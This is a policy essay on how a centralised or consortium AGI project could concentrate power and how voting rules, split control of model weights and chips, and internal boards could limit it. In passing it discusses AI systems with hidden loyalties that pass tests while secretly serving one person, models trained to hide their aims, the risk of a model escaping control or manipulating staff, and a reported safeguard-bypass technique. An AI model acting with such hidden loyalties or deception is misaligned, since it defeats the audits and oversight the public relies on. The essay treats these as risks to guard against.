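OpenAI's 2018 charter, preserved in the policy database AGORA, committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Such an agreement would also need careful legal drafting, because a promise to stop competing raises antitrust concerns.

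Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise does not appear in the company's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This allows for a consortium but does not commit OpenAI to anything specific. Anthropic has weakened a promise too. According to a February newsletter from Cravath (2026), it no longer commits to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believes it lacks a significant lead. A few months later, it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which is more useful to a consortium but raises the legal problem Felstead describes. Because companies can change these promises, a consortium should not depend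 on them.

Governments can also compel companies to contribute. Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and prioritise them over other work. Such orders are routine in defence. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that nearly all eligible Defense Department contracts contain a clause invoking the Act, and that the department has used it for the B-2 bomber and Air Force One. Using it to take over most of the country's AI compute, a possibility Hastings-Woodhouse raises, would be a far bigger and legally doubtful step. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have already turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

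Most of the Act is temporary. A stopgap law, signed in early September 2026 according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, funded the government until 11 December. The Senate's text of that law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to the same date. Congress will probably extend it again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950, though the Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Section 708 is permanent, so the antitrust defence would remain even if the power to compel expired.

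In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Senate had no counterpart bill as of August. Because the president declares national emergencies, the restriction would mostly add a public step before an order.

Officials can use orders to secure chips and computing time, which they can count, but not researchers' enthusiasm. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts, so a researcher who dislikes the project can resign, and one who stays can keep a good idea quiet. A government with several suppliers may not need to compel anyone. Desmarais reports that when Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed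 a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Competition between companies gave the government what it wanted faster than a court case over compulsion probably would have. It also left Anthropic free to refuse, which it could hardly have done inside a centralised project.

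## Finding where a consortium would concentrate power

Pooling can remove a company's freedom to refuse a government, along with other checks on power, most of which can disappear even if no one has bad intentions.

In Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson attribute the risk of concentrated power to three changes: competitors disappear, outsiders get less access to advanced AI, and the project grows closer to the executive branch of government. Their argument is about a centralised project, but the same changes might happen slowly or only in part in a consortium with outside competitors, so it helps to know their early signs.

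### Competitors disappear

A project that absorbs its rivals gains their chips, researchers and revenue, so it starts with more power than any of them had. It also eliminates the rivals that might have exposed its malpractice, and few legislators or journalists have the skill to expose it themselves.

Competition also gives companies a reason to prove that their AI serves the people who use it. A business that suspects its AI adviser of favouring the developer can switch to another developer's product. If there is only one developer, the business must accept that adviser or go without one. A small bias, repeated in millions of answers about contracts or elections, could greatly benefit the project and be almost impossible for a single user to notice.

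The best early sign that a consortium is concentrating power is a fall in outsiders' share of the country's frontier compute. If chipmakers gave the consortium priority, as in Belfield's allied partnership, competitors would fall further behind with each generation of chips, but the number of companies would not fall until some gave up. Another measure is how many outside teams could repeat the consortium's main safety tests. If none could, the public would have to rely on the consortium's own account of the results.

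### Outsiders get less access

A lone project can keep its best model to itself for a year without losing customers to a rival, and it will often have a respectable reason, such as needing more safety tests or fearing that a foreign government will copy the model. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

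The same delay matters more when AI improves faster. If some measure of AI ability doubles every six months, a project that releases its models six months late has AI twice as good as everyone else's by that measure. If AI takes over most AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, a six-month delay gives the project an eightfold advantage, and a one-year delay gives it a 64-fold advantage. AI ability is too varied for a single number to measure, but the example shows why a delay that seems harmless today might later become harmful.

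The outsiders include courts, opposition parties and newspapers as well as businesses. A newspaper using year-old AI to investigate the project might face a press office, a legal department and a lobbying team that all use the newest AI.

Some restrictions are sensible, such as preventing the public from using AI to design weapons. According to the coups report, dangerous abilities are most worrying when only one person or small group can use them, and much less so when several independent bodies can use and monitor them. An observer could therefore track how much time passes between a model's first internal use and its release, and how many people inside the project may use the unrestricted version. Power is more likely to become concentrated if the delay grows while the number of people falls.

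A consortium with strong competitors would still be under pressure to release its models. But if its members agreed on a common release date, that pressure would come only from competitors outside the consortium.

### The project joins the executive

A single project would get more of a president's limited attention. The project would gain access to secret intelligence and the use of the government's legal powers, and the president's staff would gain AI that no court or legislature had. After a few years, neither side would have much reason to expose the other's mistakes.

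The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of the value of independence. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk on 27 August 2026. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

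Lin could protect Anthropic because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. A laboratory inside a government project would find it much harder to sue the government over policy, and an employee who objected might lose their job and security clearance. The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on competition, because the executive branch put great pressure on Anthropic even though it belonged to no consortium.

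An observer should look for cases in which people in the project refused a request from the executive, and find out what happened to them. If there are no such cases after several years, either the requests were all reasonable or nobody dared to refuse. The second explanation is more likely if senior staff constantly move back and forth between the project and the president's office. If the consortium has competitors, the observer should also check whether they can still win government contracts.

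### What market shares leave out

An economist who studied only market shares would miss most of this. The sum of squared market shares is known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. For four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two largest companies merge, the index becomes 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares, so this one adds 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400, whereas merging the two smallest would add only 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would be just as concentrated. That number falls from 3.3 to 1.9 when the two largest merge, so the index is a fair guide to the loss of competitors.

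The index doesn't measure who directs the companies. Suppose the four companies stay separate, but one official can decide what the two largest train and release. Their market shares don't change, so the index is still 3,000. Counting the two as one company, because one official directs both, raises it to 5,400.

| Arrangement | Index by company | Index by who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent companies | 3,000 | 3,000 |
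| The two largest merge | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| No merger, but one official directs the two largest | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| No merger, but one official directs all four | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Filling in the right-hand column takes judgement because officials rarely have either full control or none. For example, an official may be able to block a release but not order a training run. Market shares also leave out any model that a company keeps for itself, so the most powerful AI in the country could have a market share of zero.

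### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

Official control is hardest to measure when the project is secret. By the end of the Second World War, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion in secret, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Belfield writes that a significant part of the money went into a trust account that the government hid from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress.

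The few congressional leaders who knew about the Manhattan Project hid its funding inside larger spending bills and told colleagues that the money was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Congress kept its constitutional power over spending, but most members did not know what they were funding.

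A Senate committee led by Harry Truman, which investigated military spending, wanted to visit the Manhattan Project's site at Pasco, Washington. Patterson (1945), writing from inside the War Department, recalled that the department had refused. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. By 1945 Patterson saw "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about a huge project on which its members could get no official information.

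The public found out about the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive. Most of them did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not have objected to it. A large staff is therefore weak evidence that many people can check what a project is doing, and an AI project would need far fewer employees.

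The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from spies. The project's security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), and the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed project secrets to the Soviet Union. Later secret programmes copied the project's methods, including hidden budgets, minimal notice to Congress and strict limits on what each employee knew.

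Secrecy helped the project move quickly, and few people would have wanted a public debate about the bomb in 1943. But secrecy can make governments worse at judging danger. Belfield counts it among the main causes of Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. An AI project that reported only to a few officials could produce a similar scare about China, with even fewer outsiders able to check the evidence.

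Congress regained much of its control in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission. It was able to do this partly because the bomb project had no income of its own and needed money from Congress every year. An AI project that sold its services around the world might not need that money.

### Profits, capture and dependence

A monopoly has more money to spend on politics than a competitive company, and more to protect. Suppose a project would earn $90 billion a year as the only seller, while two equal competitors would earn $40 billion each. (These proportions come from a standard textbook model of competition.) The project would gain by spending up to $50 billion a year to stop the government from licensing a rival. The rival would gain only $40 billion a year by entering the market, so it could not afford to outbid the project.

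In the same model, customers would be $35 billion a year better off with two sellers. If there are 100 million customers, the monopoly costs each of them an average of only $350 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. A company would spend far less than $50 billion on politics, but even 1% of that, $500 million, would pay for a lot of advertising and lobbying, or for stakes in media companies.

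Competition reduces this danger because companies often want different laws and expose each other's lobbying. But companies that want the same thing can lobby together, as critics suspected AI companies of doing when they asked for an antitrust exemption. The clearest warning sign would be political spending that rises with the consortium's profits, followed by laws that extend its exclusive rights. A government that receives part of those profits would also lose money by licensing a rival, so it might extend those rights with little lobbying.

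Regulatory capture can happen without any spending. An agency that oversees several companies can compare their safety tests and hear each one's complaints about the others. An agency that oversees a single project lacks both sources of information, and may need the project's own engineers to explain how its models work. The agency's staff may also hope to work for the project one day, since it will be the only employer in frontier AI.

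A further problem with a public-private project is that the government is both partner and overseer. Officials who have promised the public a successful project will be reluctant to announce that it is unsafe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in the 1970s. One warning sign is an agency that rarely overrules the project and relies on the project's own AI to inspect it.

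The project gains power over the government when the government depends on it. If one supplier's AI is worth $100 billion a year to the government and a competitor's is worth $90 billion, the better supplier can charge at most $10 billion more than the competitor. Without a competitor, it could in principle charge the full $100 billion, or ask for something other than money, such as a more lenient law. Huamani notes that the US government avoided this problem in its dispute with Anthropic because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

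A government can use its courts, police and power to seize property to take control of a warehouse or an oil well. These powers are less useful against an AI project if only the project's staff can keep its AI running and that AI already handles tax collection or air defence. Relying on a single supplier also means that one flaw could affect every government system at once. Two signs of how dependent a government has become are how long its essential services would last if the supplier withdrew and how often officials have practised switching to another.

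### When leaders no longer need people

Most of these dangers have precedents in the history of railways and oil, but the Forethought report on coups describes one that would be new. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people's cooperation. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

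If an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, each with an independent 80% chance of obeying, the probability that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If perfectly obedient AI replaces 15 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the probability rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If AI replaces all 20, nobody can stop the order by refusing.

Real officials do not decide independently. One refusal may encourage others, and people who expect a coup to succeed may join it to be on the winning side. But copies of the same AI model are much more alike than people are. If one model filled all 20 posts and had an 80% chance of obeying this order, all the copies would probably make the same choice, and the order would succeed about 80% of the time.

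The similarity of the copies could also make AI a better safeguard than people. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every post, and nobody could bribe or threaten it. But the few people who decide what the model must refuse would have enormous influence, and a president could replace them far more easily than he or she could replace an army. It is also hard to specify what AI should do when authorities disagree about the law, as they tend to in a constitutional crisis.

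Hidden loyalties would make the problem worse. An AI system might do its job and pass its tests while secretly serving one person. The coups report considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of such loyalties, because they control how the models are made. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims, although in April 2025 the report described this deception as basic and easy to discover. It could become harder to discover if AI does most of the work of developing new AI, because fewer people would see how the work is done.

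People outside a centralised project might lack the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its AI. The project could audit itself, but the AI that helped with the audit might have the same loyalty. Several developers of similar ability could use their systems to check each other's. This is a strong argument for having competitors, but it only holds if they are nearly as good as the leader.

Exclusive access to superhuman AI would be dangerous even if no AI held a government post. A small group whose AI was far better than anyone else's at strategy and persuasion could outmanoeuvre the people who would normally stop it. The rest of the country might not know how capable that AI was, because developers can keep their internal models secret.

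*AI-Enabled Coups* calls the risk alarmingly high but says that countermeasures could make it very low. According to the paper, the risk would be significantly higher with one frontier project than with several, but still serious with several. Most of its scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and many also require governments or armed forces to use it widely. Armed forces are usually cautious about new systems, though less so when they fear losing a war. The most worrying sign would be a security service that replaced many of its staff with AI from one supplier, under the command of one person.

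### Private companies concentrate power too

Private companies can also concentrate power, so they are not necessarily a safe alternative. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic completed its stock market flotation, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers paid about $94 billion and got almost no control. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions. All the ordinary shares together can never carry more than 49.9%, and Anthropic warns in its filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

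The concentration index is also misleading here. If thousands of small investors hold the other 49.9%, the sum of squared voting shares is only slightly more than 50.1², or about 2,510. That is lower than the 3,000 for the four companies in the earlier example, even though one shareholder wins every ordinary vote.

Anthropic's founders face some limits. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. If most founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. But the founders can keep their majority even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and neither they nor the trustees answer to voters.

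A public partner could bring in people able to restrain a consortium's leaders. Citizens can vote out the officials in charge, courts can overrule those officials, and a project shared with allied countries would add governments that do not owe their positions to the same leader. Even a badly run democracy has more practice at restraining powerful people than a company board.

Forethought's essay on world government takes this argument furthest. It supposes that people can make AGI do what they want, and that whoever governs the first AGI project has the final say over what the AGI should do. If the project reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, it might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own superintelligence, and its board would in effect be a world government that nobody had chosen.

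According to the essay, a private company is the least likely of the possible developers to end up in this position, because its government has an army and could take it over. Nobody has that kind of power over a project run by a leading government. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but these threats would be weaker against an alliance that included the main chip producers. Even so, the essay's preferred option is a project run by several democratic governments, which could restrain one another, whereas a company's chief executive might stop obeying the board.

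These claims are compatible but lead to different advice. Someone who trusts the government to restrain a company in time should worry more about merging the two, while someone who expects the company to get ahead too quickly for that should want governments involved from the start. The essay presents its preferences as weakly held and as one consideration among many.

Public involvement helps only if public institutions can do their work. Voters could not judge the Manhattan Project because they did not know about it. Judge Lin's ruling came about six months after the government punished Anthropic, which might be too long if AI progress were fast enough. If a company joined a consortium but its founders kept their voting majority, the public partner would add a second powerful group without weakening the first.

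### When centralising does more harm than good

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising is probably net bad, mainly because of this concentration of power and because they doubt that a merger would do much for safety or security. They have seen no plan for a single project with safeguards that are close to robust enough.

They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, good security might be possible only in a single project, or regulation of separate companies might fail. The risk of losing control of AI altogether might also be high enough to outweigh everything else. They put the probability of that kind of catastrophe below 10%, lower than many other researchers' estimates.

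That last disagreement could decide whether centralising is worthwhile. Suppose that centralising would remove a fifth of the risk of losing control of AI but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising is then worthwhile only for someone who puts the risk of losing control above 15%. At 10%, it would remove two points of risk and add three, while at 30% it would remove six and still add only three.

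The same calculation applies to a consortium with competitors, although both effects would probably be smaller. If the consortium removed a tenth of the risk of losing control and added half a percentage point to the risk of dictatorship, it would be worthwhile for anyone who put the risk of losing control above 5%. Nobody knows the real figures. People who agree about how dangerous a consortium would be for democracy may still disagree about whether to build it, because they differ on how likely losing control is.

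Some critics object to a single project even if its leaders would use their power well. Everyone else would depend on the leaders' goodwill. Even if that goodwill never ran out, they would lack an important kind of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has called non-domination. The critics also expect power to change the leaders. Most people behave decently partly because they need other people's help and approval, and leaders who no longer needed either would lose that reason. The prospect of such power would also attract the people who most wanted it.

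This objection is persuasive, but it applies equally to a private company far ahead of its competitors. It therefore supports keeping several developers more than it supports keeping the government out. It is also weaker against an international project that citizens had openly approved, though that approval would be hard to get if AI was improving quickly.

Whether a merger increases the risk depends largely on conditions in the country beforehand. If it has several companies of similar strength, independent courts and a competent regulator, merging the companies would destroy checks that already work. If one company is far ahead and its founders answer to nobody, there is less competition to lose, and a public partner could add a missing check. That benefit would be doubtful if the executive already ignored the courts and the legislature, because the company's power would pass to people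 who were no easier to restrain.

A consortium with competitors avoids the worst consequences of the choice as long as those competitors stay close to the frontier and keep enough chips to remain there. It needs the closest watching when it becomes successful, because members whose money and skills it no longer needs lose bargaining power, even if the agreement hasn't changed.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A badly designed project might also be hard to break up, because its leaders would have to hand over the model weights and might by then be strong enough to refuse. The split itself would be technically easy, since several new companies could each receive a copy of the weights.

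## Setting voting rights, access and oversight to limit that power

Founders can most easily limit a consortium's power before it gains any. They usually start with voting rights, because a treaty or charter has to settle who makes decisions. But voting rights do little to protect weaker partners unless those partners also control some of the chips and models.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose a lead government holds 52% of the votes, as in Forethought's draft treaty, and eight partner governments hold 6% each. Under simple majority rule, the lead government decides everything alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs three partners, which brings the total to 70%, and any six partners can block a decision with their combined 36%. No decision can pass without the lead government under either rule, because all eight partners together hold only 48%.

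The lead government can also choose any three of the eight partners as allies, which gives it 56 possible combinations, so it can turn to another partner if one asks too much for its vote. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, measures how often each member would turn a coalition from losing to winning if members joined one by one in random order. Under the two-thirds rule, the lead government does this whenever at least three partners have joined before it, which is true in six of its nine possible positions. Its 52% of the votes therefore gives it 67% of the voting power, and each partner has about 4%.

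Stricter rules protect the partners better but make deadlock more likely. The last column of the table assumes that the lead government proposes something and that each partner has an independent 50% chance of agreeing.

| Rule | Partners the lead government needs | Partners needed to block it | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | 0 | They cannot block it | 100% |
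| Two-thirds of votes | 3 | 6 | 86% |
| Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of members | 5 | 4 | 36% |
| 85% of votes | 6 | 3 | 14% |
| Unanimity | 8 | 1 | 0.4% |

The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the vote for amendments and for changes to members' quotas, and only the United States has enough votes to block these alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory because it is hard to design one that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on the questions they care about most, but ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. They admit that this may be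 too unusual to put into practice. In an AI consortium, a government much richer than its partners could still outspend them.

The harm from a deadlock depends on what the charter allows by default. If training continues until the members vote to stop it, the lead government can keep it going even if all eight partners object. If each large training run needs two-thirds of the votes, six partners can block it. A charter should therefore require a supermajority to continue dangerous work, not to stop it. Urgent repairs, such as fixing a security flaw, should go ahead unless a supermajority votes to stop them, because delay increases the danger.

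Intelsat used a deadline to limit deadlock. Under its interim agreements, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. For several of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. According to Forethought's history, members made most decisions unanimously anyway. A similar deadline would suit an AI consortium's building contracts, but it would be a poor way to approve a dangerous model, because the lead government would only have to wait for the requirement to fall.

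Forethought's plan for an international AGI project limits the partners' say to a short list of major decisions, including which company develops the AI and what limits to set on its values. Forethought argues that this keeps most of the benefits of an international project while making the project less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the US government.

The main proposal protects the partners by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but Forethought's draft treaty text leaves that condition out. The draft offers 23% of the shares for sale, and companies may buy them but may not vote. If only companies and private individuals bought them, and the two-thirds rule counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. The same would be true before anyone had bought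 the shares.

### Control of models and chips

A government can also impose its decisions without a vote if the models run on its territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly found themselves cut off, and their contracts gave them no remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

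The government was reportedly worried about a technique for bypassing the safeguards against using the models for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the whole order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

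The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Soon after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. These legal doubts did not keep the models running. If all of a consortium's data centres had been in the United States, partners with 48% of its votes would have been just as unable to keep its models running. Anthropic's customers could at least switch to its older models or to another company's, which the members of a centralised project could not do.

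Founders can divide physical control in several ways, none of them complete.

| What they divide | How they divide it | What the lead government can no longer do alone | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Each member country has a copy | Cut its partners off from the current model | Withhold the next model |
| Model weights | Members hold parts of the decryption key | Open a stored model | Copy a model while it is running |
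| Data centres | Half are outside the lead country | Seize all the computing power | Seize its own half |
| Data centres | All founders have access to kill switches | Break away and keep every data centre running | Disconnect the switches first |
| Training runs | Chips need permission from several governments | Start a large run on those chips | Use ordinary chips or find a flaw in the controls |

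One option in Belfield's allied partnership is to give each country a copy of the weights, which protects partners against a sudden loss of access but gives thieves more targets. If each of nine sites had an independent 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 37%. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on.

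Forethought would instead encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, "if technically feasible", so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The encryption is the easy part. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders can open the model. A computer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

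Split keys protect a model much better in storage than in use, because chips need the decrypted weights to run it, and a government that controls the building could try to copy them then. Chips could encrypt the weights during training and release them only with an oversight body's key, which is called model locking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this for delaying a model's release but notes that it doesn't prevent misuse inside the project. Founders could also confine the weights to a few heavily guarded sites. The partners would then need to verify for themselves that the sites are secure, including against the people who work there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

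Special chips could also control who may start a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on the chip's use. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic design in which a few major governments must all sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after perhaps three months, and chips without a current set stop working.

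Expiry dates would let any of these governments refuse to sign and demand concessions from the others as everyone's chips approached their deadline. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. But a group of governments might then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Chips that can prove which rules they are following would make this harder. Requiring every government's consent also lets the government most willing to take risks block any stricter rule.

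This technology isn't ready. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that good prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and a RAND report's forecast that chip controls would take several years to develop and deploy. Until the technology is ready, the partners could station their own engineers in the data centres. The engineers couldn't stop a determined host government, but they could report its actions to their own governments.

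Kill switches can also let one member hold the project hostage. If the leaders of all nine founding countries could each use them alone, and each had a 2% chance in a given year of doing so by mistake or for political advantage, the project would have a 17% chance of at least one needless shutdown that year. A better rule might let one founder stop the data centres for three days but require four to agree to a longer stop. Placing half the data centres outside the United States also means that partners who lost the American half would still have enough chips to compete.

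### Limits on what the project may do

Founders can also limit what a centralised project does. One proposal would confine it to pre-training models and testing them for safety. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. More than five independent companies would then adapt the models for particular uses and sell them. No other developer in the West could train larger models, so the companies would compete for customers without racing each other towards more dangerous AI.

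This would take away much of a monopoly's influence over its customers, because a hospital or newspaper that distrusted one company's version could buy another. But all the versions would come from one original, and a hidden loyalty the project built into it might survive in every one. The project would also need capable research agents for its safety tests, and could use them to speed up its own work or advise its leaders. The ban on other work would therefore have to cover how the project uses its own models as well as what it sells.

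Funding is another weakness of the proposal. The project could not sell to the public but would still need income. If it could set its own fee for the models, it could charge the companies enough to collect most of the monopoly profit, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the fee to the project's costs. But a government short of money could later raise the limit or let the project sell directly, and the companies could do little to stop it because none would have its own frontier model.

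A government could also require the project to sell access to models nearly as good as its best. It would be better to define "nearly" by effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips, than by a fixed delay, which allows a bigger gap in ability as progress speeds up. For example, the rule could require public access to a model with at least a tenth of the effective compute of the project's best. The public would then be at most a year behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at most four months behind if it grows a thousandfold a year.

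The project could obey such a rule on paper while charging high prices, limiting how much each customer may use, keeping its most useful tools to itself, or hiding its best model. Inspectors would need to run the same tests on the models that staff use and the models on sale, and to see the records of every large training run. Safety would justify some delays, but someone outside the project should approve them, because the project could otherwise cite safety to justify any delay.

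Customers who use a model over the internet can lose access in an afternoon, as Anthropic's customers did. Weights on a customer's own computers are much harder to take back. A later government could repeal the duty to sell weights, but models already sold would stay in use. But nobody could recall a dangerous model either. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and run models on computers they control. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this much more realistic than training frontier models at the leaders' pace.

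Hadshar and Davidson also suggest restricting a project's right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These restrictions would make it harder to turn profits into political power, but a project could get around them by paying trade associations to lobby for it or relying on the companies that sell its models to do so, and its government partner might lobby without being paid. In the United States, courts could also strike down a ban on a private company's political spending, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that corporations may spend independently on elections. Founders could avoid part of this problem by making the project a public body, which would have no shareholders seeking favourable laws, although this would bring it closer to politicians who want favourable coverage.

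A consortium needs most of these limits less when it has strong competitors. Its charter could therefore bring them into force automatically if its share of the country's frontier compute passed, say, 50%.

### Safeguards inside the project

Even with all these limits, someone inside a project has to notice when it is about to do something dangerous. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse designed seven safety features for a centralised project under the US government's direct control, without taking a position on whether to create one:

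1. rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protected channels for dissent;
2. rules for pausing work;
3. a board with binding authority;
4. internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk;
5. a division that tracks foreign AI projects and plans for crises;
6. research on how to verify international agreements;
7. limits on the use of AI to automate the project's own research.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many experts she interviewed, how she chose them, what she asked or where they disagreed, so any of the seven features might have had nearly everyone's support or come from a single conversation. The interviews are therefore weak evidence for the proposals, and the precedents she cites from nuclear safety and industry are better evidence. She also excludes the risk of concentrated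 power from the scope of her work, so her features mostly address accidents, misuse and loss of control.

The board is the most powerful of these safeguards. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise, and Congress would empower it by law to approve or forbid the project's largest training runs and certain uses of its models. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing them much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, who are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three of the five from the same party. The nuclear safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer model for binding powers.

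The AI board would vote before pre-training, after it, before staff start using a new model, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. For each vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the safety case. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, approval would take four votes, so any two members could stop the project. A deadlock would also stop it, which is the right default for these decisions.

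But the board would judge only technical safety, such as whether a model might escape human control, so it couldn't block a reliable model that a president wanted to use against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. Her design includes planning for an attempted coup by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but not for a gradual abuse of power by the people legally in charge. To guard against that, founders would need a second body, perhaps a court or a committee with members from opposing parties, to approve uses such as domestic surveillance.

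Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules make a training run easy to stop and hard to restart. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by asking a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. The staff member who asked might then have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order an immediate halt. A saboteur could misuse these rules, so she mentions a weaker version in which staff request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly.

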